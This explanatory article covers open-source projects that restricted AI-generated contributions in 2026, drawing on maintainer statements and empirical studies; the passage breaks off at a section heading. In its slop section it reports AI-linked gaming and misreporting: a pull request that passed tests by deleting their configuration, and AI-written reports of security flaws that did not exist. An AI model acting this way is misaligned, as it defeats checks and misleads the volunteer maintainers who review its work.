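# Open-source projects that ban or restrict AI-generated code contributions, 2026

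## What happened in April and May 2026?

In April and May 2026, open-source projects' bans and restrictions on AI-written code drew wide attention, largely because of the programming language Zig and RPCS3, a program that runs PlayStation 3 games on ordinary computers. Anyone may read, copy and change the source code of open-source software, and many projects also accept changes from outsiders if the developers approve them. Outsiders now often write these changes with large language models (LLMs), AI models that produce text and code. Some projects treat AI-written code like any other, others ask contributors to declare it, and a small number refuse it.

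The dispute over AI-generated contributions was already under way by April. Early in 2026, the developer-focused analyst firm RedMonk described how maintainers, who have the authority to accept or reject changes to a project's code, were losing patience with AI-written submissions. The terminal program Ghostty had started permanently banning people who submitted bad AI-generated code. The founder of the drawing tool tldraw had announced that he would automatically close every pull request (PR), or proposed code change, from outside contributors. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, had shut down a programme that paid for reports of security flaws, after six years and $86,000 in payouts.

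On 29 April Loris Cro, vice president of community at the Zig Software Foundation, published *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026) to answer what he called "a lot of speculation" about the reasons for Zig's existing ban. The text of the ban, which the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted the next day, prohibits using LLMs for bug reports, pull requests or comments, including to translate a comment into English. Cro's reason is that Zig's maintainers review newcomers' code to gain long-term contributors, and he considers people who rely on LLMs unlikely to become long-term contributors.

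RPCS3's developers were blunter, writing on X, "Please stop submitting AI slop code pull requests to RPCS3." They added that they would start banning people who submitted AI-generated code without disclosing it. Maintainers use "AI slop" to mean low-quality AI output that nobody has checked properly. The post is dated 9 May in Kotaku's *PlayStation 3 emulator devs politely ask that people stop flooding it* (2026) and 10 May in Slashdot's *PlayStation3 Emulator Devs Politely Ask Contributors to Stop Submitting 'AI Slop'* (2026), probably because of time zones. PC Gamer's *Popular PlayStation emulator clamps down on AI submissions* reported that AI-written pull requests were piling up, particularly for the macOS version, and that the developers had to revert such changes several times after they broke things badly.

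TweakTown's *RPCS3 updates its contribution guidelines after AI-generated 'slop' pull requests caused regressions* reports that RPCS3 issued new written rules a day after the post. The team threatened people who hide their use of AI or keep submitting untested output, but it did not ban AI code. devtake's *SQLite refuses agentic code* later listed RPCS3 under "Hard no" anyway.

The Lunduke Journal, a technology news outlet, listed several projects that ban LLM contributions, including the emulator QEMU, the operating systems NetBSD and Haiku, and the video recording and streaming program OBS. Several of these bans predate 2026. NetBSD changed its guidelines in May 2024, according to a report from The Register relayed in Tux Machines' *NetBSD's New Policy* (2024), and the AI policy in OBS's contribution guide dates from February 2023. QEMU was loosening its ban, and by June 2026 devtake reported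 that it accepted AI code in low-risk parts of the program.

More projects restricted AI-generated code by the end of May. Flathub, a catalogue of Linux applications, barred apps coded with AI, as discussed on the French site LinuxFr in *Flathub interdit désormais les applis codées avec de l'IA* (2026). A reader there added on 29 May that the maintainer of libxml2, a widely used library for handling XML files, had also forbidden LLMs. A reader's comment is weak evidence, but the claim is consistent with the other restrictions that month. The game engine Godot also announced a ban on substantial AI-written code in its *Contribution policy 2026*.

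### How a bug fix gets into a project

These rules all concern a procedure that most of the software's users never see. For example, an emulator might freeze whenever a player on a Mac unplugs the controller, and one of those players might know how to program.

She cannot correct the code directly, because only members whom the project has added can do that. GitHub, which hosts the code of RPCS3 and many other projects, calls these members collaborators, as Chiang (2026) explains in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*. So she copies the whole project and works on the copy, which is called a fork. The original project is "upstream" of her fork, and to upstream a change is to send it back to the original.

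A fork may last only until a fix is merged, but some continue for years. The developers of Bun, a program for running JavaScript that Anthropic bought in December 2025, keep their own fork of Zig, where they made changes that let Bun compile four times as fast. They said they had no plans to submit the improvement to Zig because of its ban on LLM-written code. Willison noted in an update that, according to a Zig core contributor, the project would not have accepted the patch anyway because it had implications for the language itself. So the episode is weaker evidence of what Zig loses through the ban than it first seemed.

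The player with the frozen game does want her fix upstream. She hunts down the cause, changes six lines, checks that the game no longer freezes on her own machine, and opens a pull request with a paragraph on what was wrong. That is her evening gone, and usually nobody pays her for it. (Some contributors do this as part of a job, especially on projects that large companies depend on.)

Her six lines then go through continuous integration (CI), in which servers automatically compile the program with each proposed change and run whatever tests the project has. CI is good at catching code that does not compile or that breaks something the project has a test for. But it cannot show whether the six lines fix the freeze or merely hide it, and no set of tests covers every PlayStation 3 game on every Mac. Cro wants contributors to have thought a change through, "rather than just submitting a random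 solution that happens to pass CI".

A maintainer then has to review the fix, which is the slow part. He has to work out what the old lines were for, why they caused the freeze, and whether the new ones will misbehave with another brand of controller or on Windows. He will probably want somebody to run it. PC Gamer reported that only one member of the RPCS3 team uses macOS, and that this person also does most of the testing on Apple machines. Every Mac fix therefore goes to the same person. The maintainer asks a question, the player answers and sends a revised version, CI runs again, and the maintainer rereads the code. Cro admits that a maintainer could often have made the change himself with less effort than it takes to bring a contributor's version up to standard.

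Only some projects have paid maintainers. The Zig Software Foundation asks the public for small monthly donations, and RPCS3 invites its users to support two lead developers, known as Nekotekina and kd-11, on Patreon. Neither project pays anyone per review through these donations. According to Cro, outside contributions do not pay the bills and are often "a source of extra labor and friction".

If the maintainer is satisfied, he merges the pull request, and the six lines become part of the project's code. Three weeks later, another user may report that the emulator no longer recognises two controllers at once. This is a regression, a change that breaks something that used to work. If the player is still around, she knows those lines and may be able to fix them in an hour. Cro expects Zig's contributors to answer for their code in this way for some time after the merge. If she has vanished,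 the maintainer must either learn the code from scratch or revert her change, which brings back the original freeze.

### Why AI upsets the arrangement

An LLM cuts the player's evening of work to a few minutes. She, or somebody who cannot program, can describe the freeze to a model and get a tidy patch with a confident explanation. An autonomous agent, an AI program that works without a person directing each step, can even submit the patch. The maintainer's work stays nearly the same. He can ask a model to help him read the patch, but he still has to decide whether to believe the model, and he has to deal with any regression.

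*To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined the AI rules of 67 prominent open-source projects and communities and found that this imbalance was behind much of the rule-making. The paper notes that making code easier to generate does not necessarily make it easier to review. It quotes a maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, who observed that AI "changes the cost balance between generating and reviewing code".

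Suppose a project's volunteers have ten hours a week for reviewing, and each pull request takes them an hour. If a pull request takes an evening to write, perhaps eight arrive in a week and the volunteers review them all. If it takes ten minutes, perhaps forty arrive and thirty have to wait. Nobody can tell beforehand which ten deserve the time, so a careful contributor's fix may wait with the rest. Good pull requests to Zig sat unreviewed for long periods, and Cro worries that the contributors lost interest. He says Zig's growth had already brought in more contributions than its core team could handle, and AI made the shortage of reviewers worse.

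People who did not understand a program used to be mostly unable to write a change that looked right, so maintainers could reject many bad submissions at a glance. LLMs have made appearance a less reliable clue. The OBS maintainers gave this as a reason for their policy in 2023, when they warned of "plausible-sounding, but wrong code" based on false assumptions about how OBS works internally. CI easily catches code that does not compile. A patch that compiles and reads well but is wrong takes far more work to review, because only a person who knows the program will find the fault. Asking the contributor about it may not help either. Cro describes contributors who denied using an LLM but, as the discussion went on, were plainly passing the reviewers' questions to one and pasting back its mistakes.

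Long pull requests are also a problem, even when the author is experienced. Yang and colleagues describe a 19,000-line pull request that a member of the technical steering committee of Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, generated with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Reviewing it at 500 lines an hour would take 38 hours. More than 80 developers signed a petition for a project-wide ban on AI-assisted contributions.

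Better AI code would presumably solve some of the problem, since reviewers would have fewer bad patches to deal with. *Rules regarding AI generated patches*, from the developers of the drafting program FreeCAD, describes some of the AI patches reaching open-source projects as more or less fine and others as convoluted and badly designed. Quality can also change fast. Willison quotes Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, as saying that AI-written reports of security holes had been "mostly known for being unwanted slop", which took little effort to produce but a lot to answer, and that within a few months they had become very good. With early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed hundreds of vulnerabilities in Firefox.

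Mozilla's results are evidence that AI output can be useful, but they apply only partly to a volunteer reviewing a stranger's pull request. Mozilla chose the model and ran it on code its engineers knew. The volunteer does not know which model wrote the patch, what prompt the stranger gave it, or whether anyone ran the code.

If the models do get good enough, the stranger's patch becomes much less useful. Willison repeats a question he had seen circulating, which is why a maintainer should spend time reviewing and discussing a pull request mostly written by an LLM when he could give the same problem to his own LLM. He would at least know what he had asked for. But he wouldn't have the player's Mac to test the fix on, or her help three weeks later when the second controller stops working.

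## How large was the flood of AI-generated pull requests, and what was in it?

Most descriptions of the flood come from maintainers who didn't count the pull requests. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 of the most popular projects on GitHub for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop. The monthly number peaked in May 2026, when people opened 342 of them. That is far fewer than the word "flood" suggests, but the search missed any slop that hadn't been marked, and many maintainers probably don't bother to mark it.

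### What maintainers marked as slop

The three researchers, from the University of Namur in Belgium, began with an existing list of popular, mature and active repositories (where projects keep their code). They had noticed that maintainers often retitle or label bad pull requests, so they searched titles for "slop", "ai junk" and "ai spam", and looked for labels such as "slop", "ai-spam" and "rejected ai". They found 1,959 pull requests. Raskin checked them by hand and discarded 173 false matches, for instance where "slop" meant something else in that project. The remaining 1,786 came from only 76 repositories.

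The earliest AI-generated pull request in the data dates from July 2024, and for about a year there were never more than five a month. The count rose to 13 in September 2025 and 50 in October. It was 62 in January 2026 and climbed to 342 in May, followed by 327 in June and 335 in July. The data end there, so they don't show whether the count had levelled off.

Two projects received 42% of the flagged pull requests. Transformers, the AI company Hugging Face's library for running AI models, received 454, and click, a Python library for writing command-line programs, received 291. Half of the affected projects received fewer than five over the two years. Most of the 1,074 senders had only one flagged pull request, although one person sent 52.

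Flagged pull requests are usually small. The median one changes two files, adds 33 lines and deletes two, though a few very large ones raise the average to about 1,400 added lines. The 19,000-line submission that upset Node.js developers was therefore not typical. Raskin and colleagues compare their sample with a 2014 study of 166,884 pull requests, which predates AI coding tools, and the median there was also two files changed, so maintainers can't identify slop by its size.

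Maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786 pull requests, or 0.6%, against about 85% in the 2014 study. A maintainer who labels a pull request "slop" has usually decided to reject it already, so the 0.6% can't be taken as the merge rate for all AI-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) puts the chance that a project merges an agent's pull request at 84.3% for Anthropic's Claude, 73.5% for OpenAI's Codex and 43% for an agent called Devin. Those figures come from projects where agents were already part of the work, and a project's own developers presumably sent many of the pull requests, so the chance is probably lower for a stranger's patch.

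Half of the unmerged pull requests were closed within about six and a half hours, and the average was just over three days. The median one received one comment. These figures don't measure how much work the maintainers did, because a pull request that closes after six hours may have taken someone ten seconds or most of an afternoon to handle.

Only 13.9% of the senders said at the outset that they had used AI, and another 1.6% admitted it after a maintainer asked. Some of the rest may not have used AI, since Raskin and colleagues relied on the maintainers' judgement, and an inexperienced person can write bad code unaided. Only 4.1% of senders protested, which suggests that the maintainers were mostly right, but this evidence is not very strong because a newcomer whose first attempt is labelled "slop" may leave without protesting.

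Two-thirds of the pull requests were linked to an issue, an entry in the project's public list of bugs and requests. So most senders, or their agents, were at least working on something that a project had listed. The maintainers' most common reasons for closing or flagging the result were these:

| Reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| No reason given | 439 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 |
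| The change made no sense | 122 |
| "Looks AI to me", and nothing more | 117 |
| The change had no value | 92 |
| Broke the project's other rules for contributors | 88 |
| The sender's profile was suspicious | 82 |
| Duplicated another open pull request | 76 |
| Not enough sign of testing | 67 |
| The fix did not fix the problem | 64 |

A pull request can appear in several rows, and the table leaves out cases where an automated bot gave the reason. The table counts 439 pull requests that received no explanation, about a quarter of the 1,779 that Raskin and colleagues could still examine (seven had vanished from GitHub), although they write that most received none. The true number is probably higher than 439, because their complete list of reasons, bots included, adds up to 1,760, which is fewer than the number of pull requests even though some have several reasons. Most of the unexplained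 cases were in transformers and click, and the researchers suspect that tired maintainers had stopped replying.

Many of the stated complaints would apply equally to a human's bad patch. Some contributors submitted fixes for faults that could never occur in practice, after an automatic checker raised a false alarm. One pull request to Uptime Kuma, a website monitoring tool, passed the automatic tests by deleting their configuration. Maintainers objected to AI on principle in only nine cases. But the 117 pull requests that merely looked AI-generated, and some that broke an AI policy, may have contained good code that no maintainer assessed.

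### Why the true number is higher

The count is a lower bound because it depends on maintainers labelling AI slop as such. The search misses a bad pull request if the maintainer deletes it, closes it with "no thanks", or calls it "spam" or "low effort". Raskin and colleagues checked how many of their matches were wrong but had no way to check how many cases they missed. They also looked only at well-known GitHub projects, which probably attract more slop than obscure ones and are more likely to have a label for it.

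The total number of AI-written pull requests is far larger. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) cites a GitHub figure of more than 17 million a month from agents by June 2026. Many of these must come from agents working on their users' own code, and nobody knows how many were bad. But if one in 10,000 was a poor submission to a stranger's project, there would be 1,700 such submissions a month across GitHub, about five times the peak in the Namur count.

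The steep rise is doubtful for a different reason. Part of it could be a change in vocabulary, as Raskin and colleagues acknowledge. "AI slop" became a popular phrase in 2025, and a maintainer who would once have closed a pull request as "invalid" might now title it "slop". May 2026 had the most newly affected projects, 14, and RPCS3's complaint about "AI slop" was in the news that month. Bad pull requests may have reached more projects then, or more maintainers may have learned the word. I would guess both happened, but the count doesn't show how much each contributed.

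### What changed in 2025

Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, measured changes in project activity, so they didn't have to rely on the terms maintainers used. The title compares the flood to a DDoS attack, in which attackers knock out a website by sending it more requests than it can answer. The researchers collected 1,224,374 pull requests and 822,133 issues from 294 widely used projects that regularly receive outside contributions, covering January 2023 to December 2025. They then compared 2025 with what they would have expected from the two earlier years.

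To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose a group of projects received about 100 pull requests a week throughout 2023 and 2024, varying between 95 and 105. A statistical model uses that level and variation to forecast 2025 as if nothing had changed. If the projects received 107 a week instead, the extra seven are the estimated effect of whatever was new in 2025. The model also estimates the probability that such a gap is more than ordinary variation. That probability was above 99% for all the pull request results below.

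The actual number of pull requests in 2025 was 6.8% above the forecast, or about 520 extra a week and 27,000 over the year. That averages fewer than two extra a week for each of the 294 projects, but the increase was very uneven. Kibana, a data-charting program, averaged 364 pull requests a week in 2024 and 545 in 2025. The company Elastic develops Kibana, so much of that growth may have come from its own staff.

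The share of pull requests that projects merged fell by only 1.06% overall, but it fell much more among one-time contributors, meaning people who sent a project exactly one pull request or issue. Their merge rate in 2025 was 18.18% below the forecast in relative terms. In absolute terms, it fell by nine percentage points, from roughly one in two to roughly two in five.

One-time contributors didn't supply much of the extra volume, either. Across all 294 projects, they sent about 25 more pull requests a week than expected, while returning contributors sent nearly 500 more. So in 2025, at least, the extra pull requests to review came overwhelmingly from returning contributors, whose merge rate fell by only 3.45%. This doesn't fit well with the idea of many strangers each submitting one bad patch and disappearing. Oddly, the overall merge rate fell by less than the rate for either group, even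 though the two groups together include everybody. This may be because Afroz and colleagues modelled each series separately, but the mismatch is still a reason to trust the direction of these results more than the exact percentages.

The method cannot prove that AI caused any of this. Afroz and colleagues didn't know which pull requests involved AI, and they had no comparison group of projects unaffected by it. Anything else that changed in 2025 would contribute to the same gap. One possible factor is GitHub's growth. According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, developers merged about 25 million pull requests a month in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by 2026. AI presumably caused some of that growth, but not necessarily all of it.

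Afroz and colleagues tested their model by pretending that the change had come in January 2024, a year early, to see whether an effect would still appear. They found no significant effect for pull requests, which makes ordinary growth a less likely explanation for the 2025 results. They did find one for issues, so something was already changing there before 2025. The issue results were odd anyway, because the number of issues fell when the researchers had expected it to rise.

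The data also end just before the steepest part of the rise that Raskin and colleagues found, so a 6.8% increase in 2025 doesn't rule out a much worse 2026.

### Why people send them

Before analysing the repositories, Afroz and colleagues read 12 blog posts, 24 Reddit threads and 13 discussions on a mailing list for open-source mentors. Several writers blamed the job market. Employers can see a person's contributions on their GitHub profile, and one Reddit user wrote, "Markets are tough, so there's incentive to farm GitHub contributions for resumes". Another suspected that some people were building up respectable-looking profiles to later slip malicious code into a project. Others pointed to bounties, the payments that some projects offer for finding or fixing a bug.

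All of this is what recipients and observers of the pull requests believe about the senders. Raskin and colleagues call the motives unclear and suggest, besides profile-building, curiosity about what an agent can do and a sincere but clumsy wish to help. Their figures give only modest support to the profile-building theory. Someone building a profile would probably send many pull requests, but most senders had just one that a maintainer flagged. They may, however, have sent others that nobody labelled or that went to projects outside the 10,000.

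A busy GitHub profile carries little weight with most maintainers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey of code reviewers in which only 23.4% gave an active profile much weight when deciding how to treat a pull request. More than 80% gave much weight to a professional response to their first comments. A busy profile may be more likely to impress an employer who only glances at it.

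### What happened at curl

Money is the easiest motive to test, because a project can stop paying for reports. curl had paid for reports of security flaws since April 2019. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Daniel Stenberg counted 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards, though RedMonk put the rewards at $86,000. He was proud of the programme, but by 2025 people were sending in convincing AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist, and volunteers had to spend time disproving each one. Afroz and colleagues report that the share of valid reports fell from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty. Stenberg ended the payments on 31 January 2026, in what he called "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting".

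AI tools were already finding real flaws by then. In his newsletter *Daniel's week* of 13 December 2025, Stenberg dismissed two of that week's six reports as clear slop, but said AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities that curl was about to announce.

Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) says that by April the slop was no longer a problem and the share of reports that were confirmed vulnerabilities was back to 15 or 16%, about where it had been before AI. Yet reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, and almost all of them involved AI. The end of the bounty doesn't explain why more reports came in, or why they were better. When Stenberg asked other projects on the social network Mastodon, people from more than two dozen, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they saw the same trend. The poll was informal, but it suggests that better AI models contributed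 more to the change than the end of the bounty did.

In *ignore the slop*, published on 22 October 2026, Stenberg again wrote that slop reports had been "practically gone" since the spring. He no longer called AI-assisted reports slop, he wrote, because they were typically accurate. His remaining complaints were that they ran to hundreds of lines and often described ordinary bugs as security holes.

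A batch from Anthropic shows how this works out in practice. At curl's request, the company scanned the code with its OSS-Scanner service and in November sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reported that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all. The last was so wrong that its suggested fix would have created the very hole it warned about. So 41 of the 45 identified something worth fixing, but only one in nine was what it claimed to be. (The maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which lowers that figure.)

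Accurate reports were exhausting too, because they needed fixes as well as checking, and real vulnerabilities also needed a public notice. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg described all the key maintainers as "strained, overloaded". On 26 October, curl began handling its less serious vulnerabilities in public so that more people could help, but it has not brought back the bounty.

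Pull requests followed the reports by a few months. In *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026, Stenberg described a steep rise in changes made with AI over the previous month. The quality was uneven, and he suspected that some contributors pasted in long AI-written explanations because they didn't understand what their agent had produced. The project limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI.

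Stenberg sounded happier in his newsletter of 5 December. Curl would merge code from more people in 2026, and from many more first-time authors, than in any earlier year. He thought AI was clearly part of the reason, since it gave newcomers "the help and confidence they need". In his newsletter of 21 November, he had reported that five of the year's newcomers already had ten or more changes merged, but he didn't say whether those five used AI. The maintainers still approve every contribution by hand, with help from AI review bots, and Stenberg now spends more of his time reviewing.

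## How common are outright bans?

curl's maintainers merge AI-assisted code if it is good enough, and so do most well-known projects that have written rules on the subject. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 AI policies and found that 83.3% permit or encourage AI-generated code, while 14.9% forbid it. These are shares of policies, not of projects. Most of the popular projects they searched had no AI policy that they could find, and only about 2% had a ban.

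### How the researchers found 281 policies

They began with the 2,000 GitHub repositories that had the most stars, which users award to projects they like or want to follow. They left out forks, repositories with fewer than 100 commits (recorded changes) and any that had no commit in 2026. They then looked for AI rules in three kinds of file:

- 33 repositories had a separate policy file, usually called AI_POLICY.md.
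- 1,428 had a general guide for contributors. 317 of these guides contained a term such as "AI" or "LLM", and 228 turned out to have rules on contributors' use of AI. Many of the others mentioned AI only because the project itself was about AI.
- 775 had a file of instructions for coding agents, such as AGENTS.md. Of these, 118 contained the word "policy" and 34 had rules for contributors.

Some repositories had rules in more than one place, so the total was 245. The researchers then added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel, the Apache Software Foundation and Zig.

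The search found no AI policy in 1,755 of the 2,000 repositories (88%). Of all 281 policies, 42 forbid AI-generated code. Those 42 would be 2.1% of the original 2,000 repositories, but the true share is a little lower because the researchers added Zig by hand.

The search probably missed some bans. Servo, a browser engine, publishes its ban in an online handbook, and the search could miss a project that does the same if its contributor guide never mentions AI. But the search would have had to miss about 160 bans, nearly four times as many as it found, for even 10% of the 2,000 repositories to have one.

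A project without a policy hasn't necessarily agreed to take AI code, of course. Its maintainers can still close any pull request they dislike.

### What the policies permit and forbid

The three researchers each classified a third of the policies. As a check, two of them independently classified the same 30 policies on six points each and agreed on 162 of the 180 decisions. That is good agreement for this kind of work, though the number of bans could still be off by a few.

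Of the 281 policies, 214 permit AI-generated code, 20 encourage it, 42 forbid it and five don't address code. Only 15 policies (5.3%), including those of Zig and the video downloader yt-dlp, forbid AI in contributions of any kind.

More policies forbid AI in conversation than in code. Seventy-eight of them (27.8%) ban it from comments, discussions or code reviews, and only 39 expressly allow it there. Nix, a tool for installing software, has the rule "Human communication must remain human", and the developers of the database DuckDB may hide comments they believe an AI wrote. So a fair number of projects will accept an AI-written patch but not an AI-written answer to a question about it. Cro's complaint about pasted LLM answers may explain why. For bug and security reports, 44 policies permit AI, 41 forbid it, and more than two-thirds don't address it.

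Projects that allow AI-generated code usually set conditions. Hora and colleagues found that 67.3% of the policies require close human involvement, such as reviewing the code, testing it and being able to explain it. Contributors must disclose their use of AI under 48.8% of the policies, and 43.4% explicitly make them responsible for the result. Only three policies accept fully automated work. Under the guide for Gemini Voyager, one of the more relaxed projects, contributors don't need to understand every line their agent produced.

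Many of the 83.3% of policies that allow AI code impose these conditions. In total, 189 policies require close human involvement. Even if these included all 42 bans and all five policies that don't address code, 142 of the 234 policies that allow AI code would still require it. Most of the permissive projects therefore rule out patches the contributor hasn't read, as Zig does, but unlike Zig they allow LLM-generated code that the contributor has checked carefully.

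### What projects threaten to do about slop

Hora and colleagues also recorded each measure against AI slop that the policies set out. They found 188, of ten kinds:

| Countermeasure | Times found | Share of the 188 |
|---|---|---|
| Close the pull request with little or no review | 91 | 48.4% |
| Ban or block the user | 39 | 20.8% |
| Disallow autonomous agents | 26 | 13.8% |
| Restrict new or outside contributors | 9 | 4.8% |
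| Require approval before a pull request | 6 | 3.2% |
| Add instructions for agents | 4 | 2.1% |
| Label the pull request | 4 | 2.1% |
| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 | 1.6% |
| Stop accepting pull requests | 3 | 1.6% |
| Denounce the user publicly | 3 | 1.6% |

The percentages are shares of measures, not projects. The first row counts 91 measures that call for closing slop immediately. If each came from a different policy, about a third of the 281 policies would have one.

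Only 26 policies, fewer than one in ten, expressly prohibit autonomous agents. The researchers nonetheless conclude that such agents "remain largely forbidden". Their conclusion is better supported if one also counts the policies that require close human involvement, since an agent working alone can't satisfy them.

A few projects address agents directly. The contributor guide of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, tells any fully autonomous agent to stop and remove llama.cpp from its list of targets. This works only if the agent reads the file and follows it, and an agent whose owner has told it to submit as many patches as possible might not do either.

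All of this describes written rules. Hora and colleagues didn't measure how often maintainers carry out the threats, or whether the threats reduce slop.

### How new the policies are

To see how policies change, the researchers traced the history of 92 separate AI policy files found in the 10,000 most popular repositories. Eight of the files date from 2025 and 84 from 2026.

That makes AI policies look newer than they are. Most separate policy files date from 2026, but early rules often went into existing documents, such as OBS's contribution guide in 2023 and NetBSD's guidelines in 2024. The 92 files don't include these documents. Yang and colleagues did include them, and half of the GitHub projects in their sample had adopted their AI rules by November 2025. However, they stopped collecting in February 2026, so their sample makes policies look older than they are.

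Just over half of the 92 files had changed at least once, and the median length of those files grew from 45 lines to 50. Developers gave a clear reason for only 31 of the changes. Of these, eight were about the quality of AI contributions, seven were about disclosure, and only three restricted the use of AI further. Two of those three barred AI from tasks labelled as easy, which projects often set aside for beginners.

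### Why other counts give different shares

An earlier study by two of the same researchers, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), found more opposition. It examined the 1,000 most popular repositories and found 118 AI policies, of which 60 welcomed AI contributions, 32 permitted them and 26 (22%) discouraged them. The later paper reports that the permissive share rose from 78% to 83.3% in a few months, and cites this as a sign that projects aren't moving towards restriction.

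This comparison is weak because the categories changed. The earlier study's "discouraged" category included Mastodon, a social network whose developers wrote that they "generally do not encourage AI-assisted contributions" but did not prohibit them. The later study counted only policies that forbid AI. It also covered twice as many repositories, plus the 36 hand-picked additions. Identifying a trend would require classifying the same projects at two different times by the same rules.

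Yang and colleagues classify 14 of their 67 projects (21%) as "prohibitionist". They found 37 projects with AI rules among the 800 most-starred repositories, and another 30 by following links from the discussions that shaped those rules. Maintainers debating a policy are likely to link to the best-known bans, so this method probably finds more bans than a random sample would. Yang and colleagues state that they weren't trying to estimate how common each kind of policy is.

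They sorted the projects by their reasoning more than by how strict they are:

- **Prohibition (14 projects).** The maintainers object to letting AI-generated code into the project at all, often because nobody can be sure where it came from or under what licence. They don't want to review it, however good it looks.
- **Boundaries with accountability (40 projects).** AI code may come in, but under rules written specially for it. At CloudNativePG, which manages databases, "The AI generated it" is never an acceptable answer to a reviewer.
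- **Quality first (13 projects).** The maintainers apply the same standards to all code and don't much care how the contributor wrote it. "We're not interested in policing tooling," wrote the developers of Oh My Zsh, a set of extensions for the command line. curl belongs here too.

The groups overlap, and 23 of the 67 projects mixed approaches. In the middle group, 43% of projects refuse some kinds of AI contribution outright, such as pull requests written entirely by AI. Including the prohibitionist projects that do the same brings the total to about 30. So 21% of the sample has a "ban" if the word means a general refusal of AI, and roughly 45% does if it includes partial refusals.

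The same difficulty arises with individual projects. Godot announced in 2026 that humans must write all its code, but it still allows AI for small jobs like code completion if the contributor discloses it. Hora and colleagues also quote a Godot guideline under which changes of fewer than 15 lines normally count as trivial rather than "substantial" code. Researchers might reasonably record this policy as either a ban or permission with strict limits.

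The measured share of projects with bans depends as much on which projects are sampled as on the definitions used. Ranking repositories by stars brings in many AI tools, whose developers are unlikely to object to AI code. Several of the projects that encourage it are AI tools, including Agent Skills and GitHub's Spec Kit. Sampling only from GitHub also misses some opponents of AI code, because they have left the site. Yang and colleagues report that Zig moved to a rival site, Codeberg, and expected fewer violations of its ban there because GitHub had promoted its AI features heavily. Zig is in the 281 only because the researchers added it by hand, and they can't have known of every project in the same position.

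RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* (2026) covers 87 organisations, 72 of which have a formal policy. Most of those policies permit AI-assisted contributions. RedMonk explains that the survey grew from 32 organisations to 70 by early March partly because readers suggested others. These readers had presumably been following the dispute, so the list is likely to favour projects whose policies attracted attention. It also counts a foundation as one organisation even if its policy covers many projects.

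RedMonk's survey is more useful for showing where the bans are. They first clustered in operating systems and other low-level software such as Gentoo, NetBSD and QEMU, where reviewers' time is scarcest. They have since spread to desktop programs like the image editor GIMP, to the game engine LÖVE and to Forgejo, which people use to run their own code-hosting sites. RedMonk found that most policies are based more on concerns about code quality and reviewers' workload than on copyright. These ratings rest on its own reading of each policy, and it acknowledges that other researchers might rate them differently.

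Open Source Says No, an online catalogue, listed 22 projects under "Banned" on 11 November 2026. This count can't show what percentage of open-source projects ban AI-generated code, because visitors suggest projects, an automated check looks for a policy, and nobody samples the rest. The list omits yt-dlp, for example, which bans every kind of AI contribution. Another catalogue, the Slopfree Software Index, has an entry for Creative Commons, which has a single ban covering all its current open-source projects.

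The 22 bans also vary in strictness. The maintainer of stb, a set of small code libraries, won't accept even a bug report that an AI has analysed. The ban at pdfcpu, a program for processing PDF files, covers only work created "substantially" by AI. The ban at Immich, a photo manager, is worded as a request: "We ask you not to open PRs generated with an LLM."

Some projects' bans share wording. The ban at ArchiveTune, a music player for Android, is identical to yt-dlp's, and gh-dash, a command-line program for browsing GitHub, uses a sentence from Zig's. Veloren, a game project, describes AI output as "presumed to be tainted", as NetBSD does. A project that wants a ban can evidently borrow one in a few minutes, so the number of bans may be a poor measure of how many communities have thought the question through for themselves.

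### Projects that changed their minds

Meilisearch, a search engine that companies build into their websites and apps, went from requiring disclosure of AI use to banning AI-generated contributions from outsiders within about three months. In August 2026, its contributor guide required people to "transparently disclose any usage of generative AI tooling", according to Hora and colleagues. By 11 November, according to Open Source Says No, the guide barred outside contributors from submitting "any content generated by generative AI tooling", including code, tests, documentation and comments. Both versions give the same examples of AI tools in the same order, so the developers seem to have edited the old rule rather than written a new one.

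The ban applies only to outside contributors, so Meilisearch's own developers can still use AI. It also may not cover all the company's code. The *Contributing* guide for Meilisearch's JavaScript client, a separate and smaller project, has also had a disclosure rule, which a note as short as "Used GitHub Copilot for autocompletion" would satisfy. A study done in August would have counted Meilisearch as permitting AI with disclosure, while one done in November would have counted it as banning AI.

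Hora and colleagues cite NetBox, a program that network engineers use to keep track of their equipment, as a project that lifted a ban. Its developers described the change to their rules as "Remove prohibition on AI-generated PRs and add guidance to AGENTS.md".

However, the ban that NetBox's developers dropped was narrower than this description suggests, because it covered only patches written entirely by AI. Before the change, NetBox rejected contributions of "solely AI-generated content" and required a human to submit every pull request. An apparently older version of the guide used the phrase "solely AI-generated or reproduced content", which is hardly broader. Under either wording, a person could use an LLM for part of the work.

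## What do the rules of NetBSD, QEMU, Haiku and OBS prohibit?

The Lunduke Journal listed NetBSD, QEMU, Haiku and OBS as projects that ban LLM contributions, but some of their rules, like NetBox's, are narrower than that description suggests. QEMU's rule comes closest to a complete ban on AI-written patches. NetBSD's developers can ask for permission to use LLM code, and OBS's maintainers discourage some AI assistance without forbidding it. Haiku's community disagrees about what its rule forbids.

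### NetBSD

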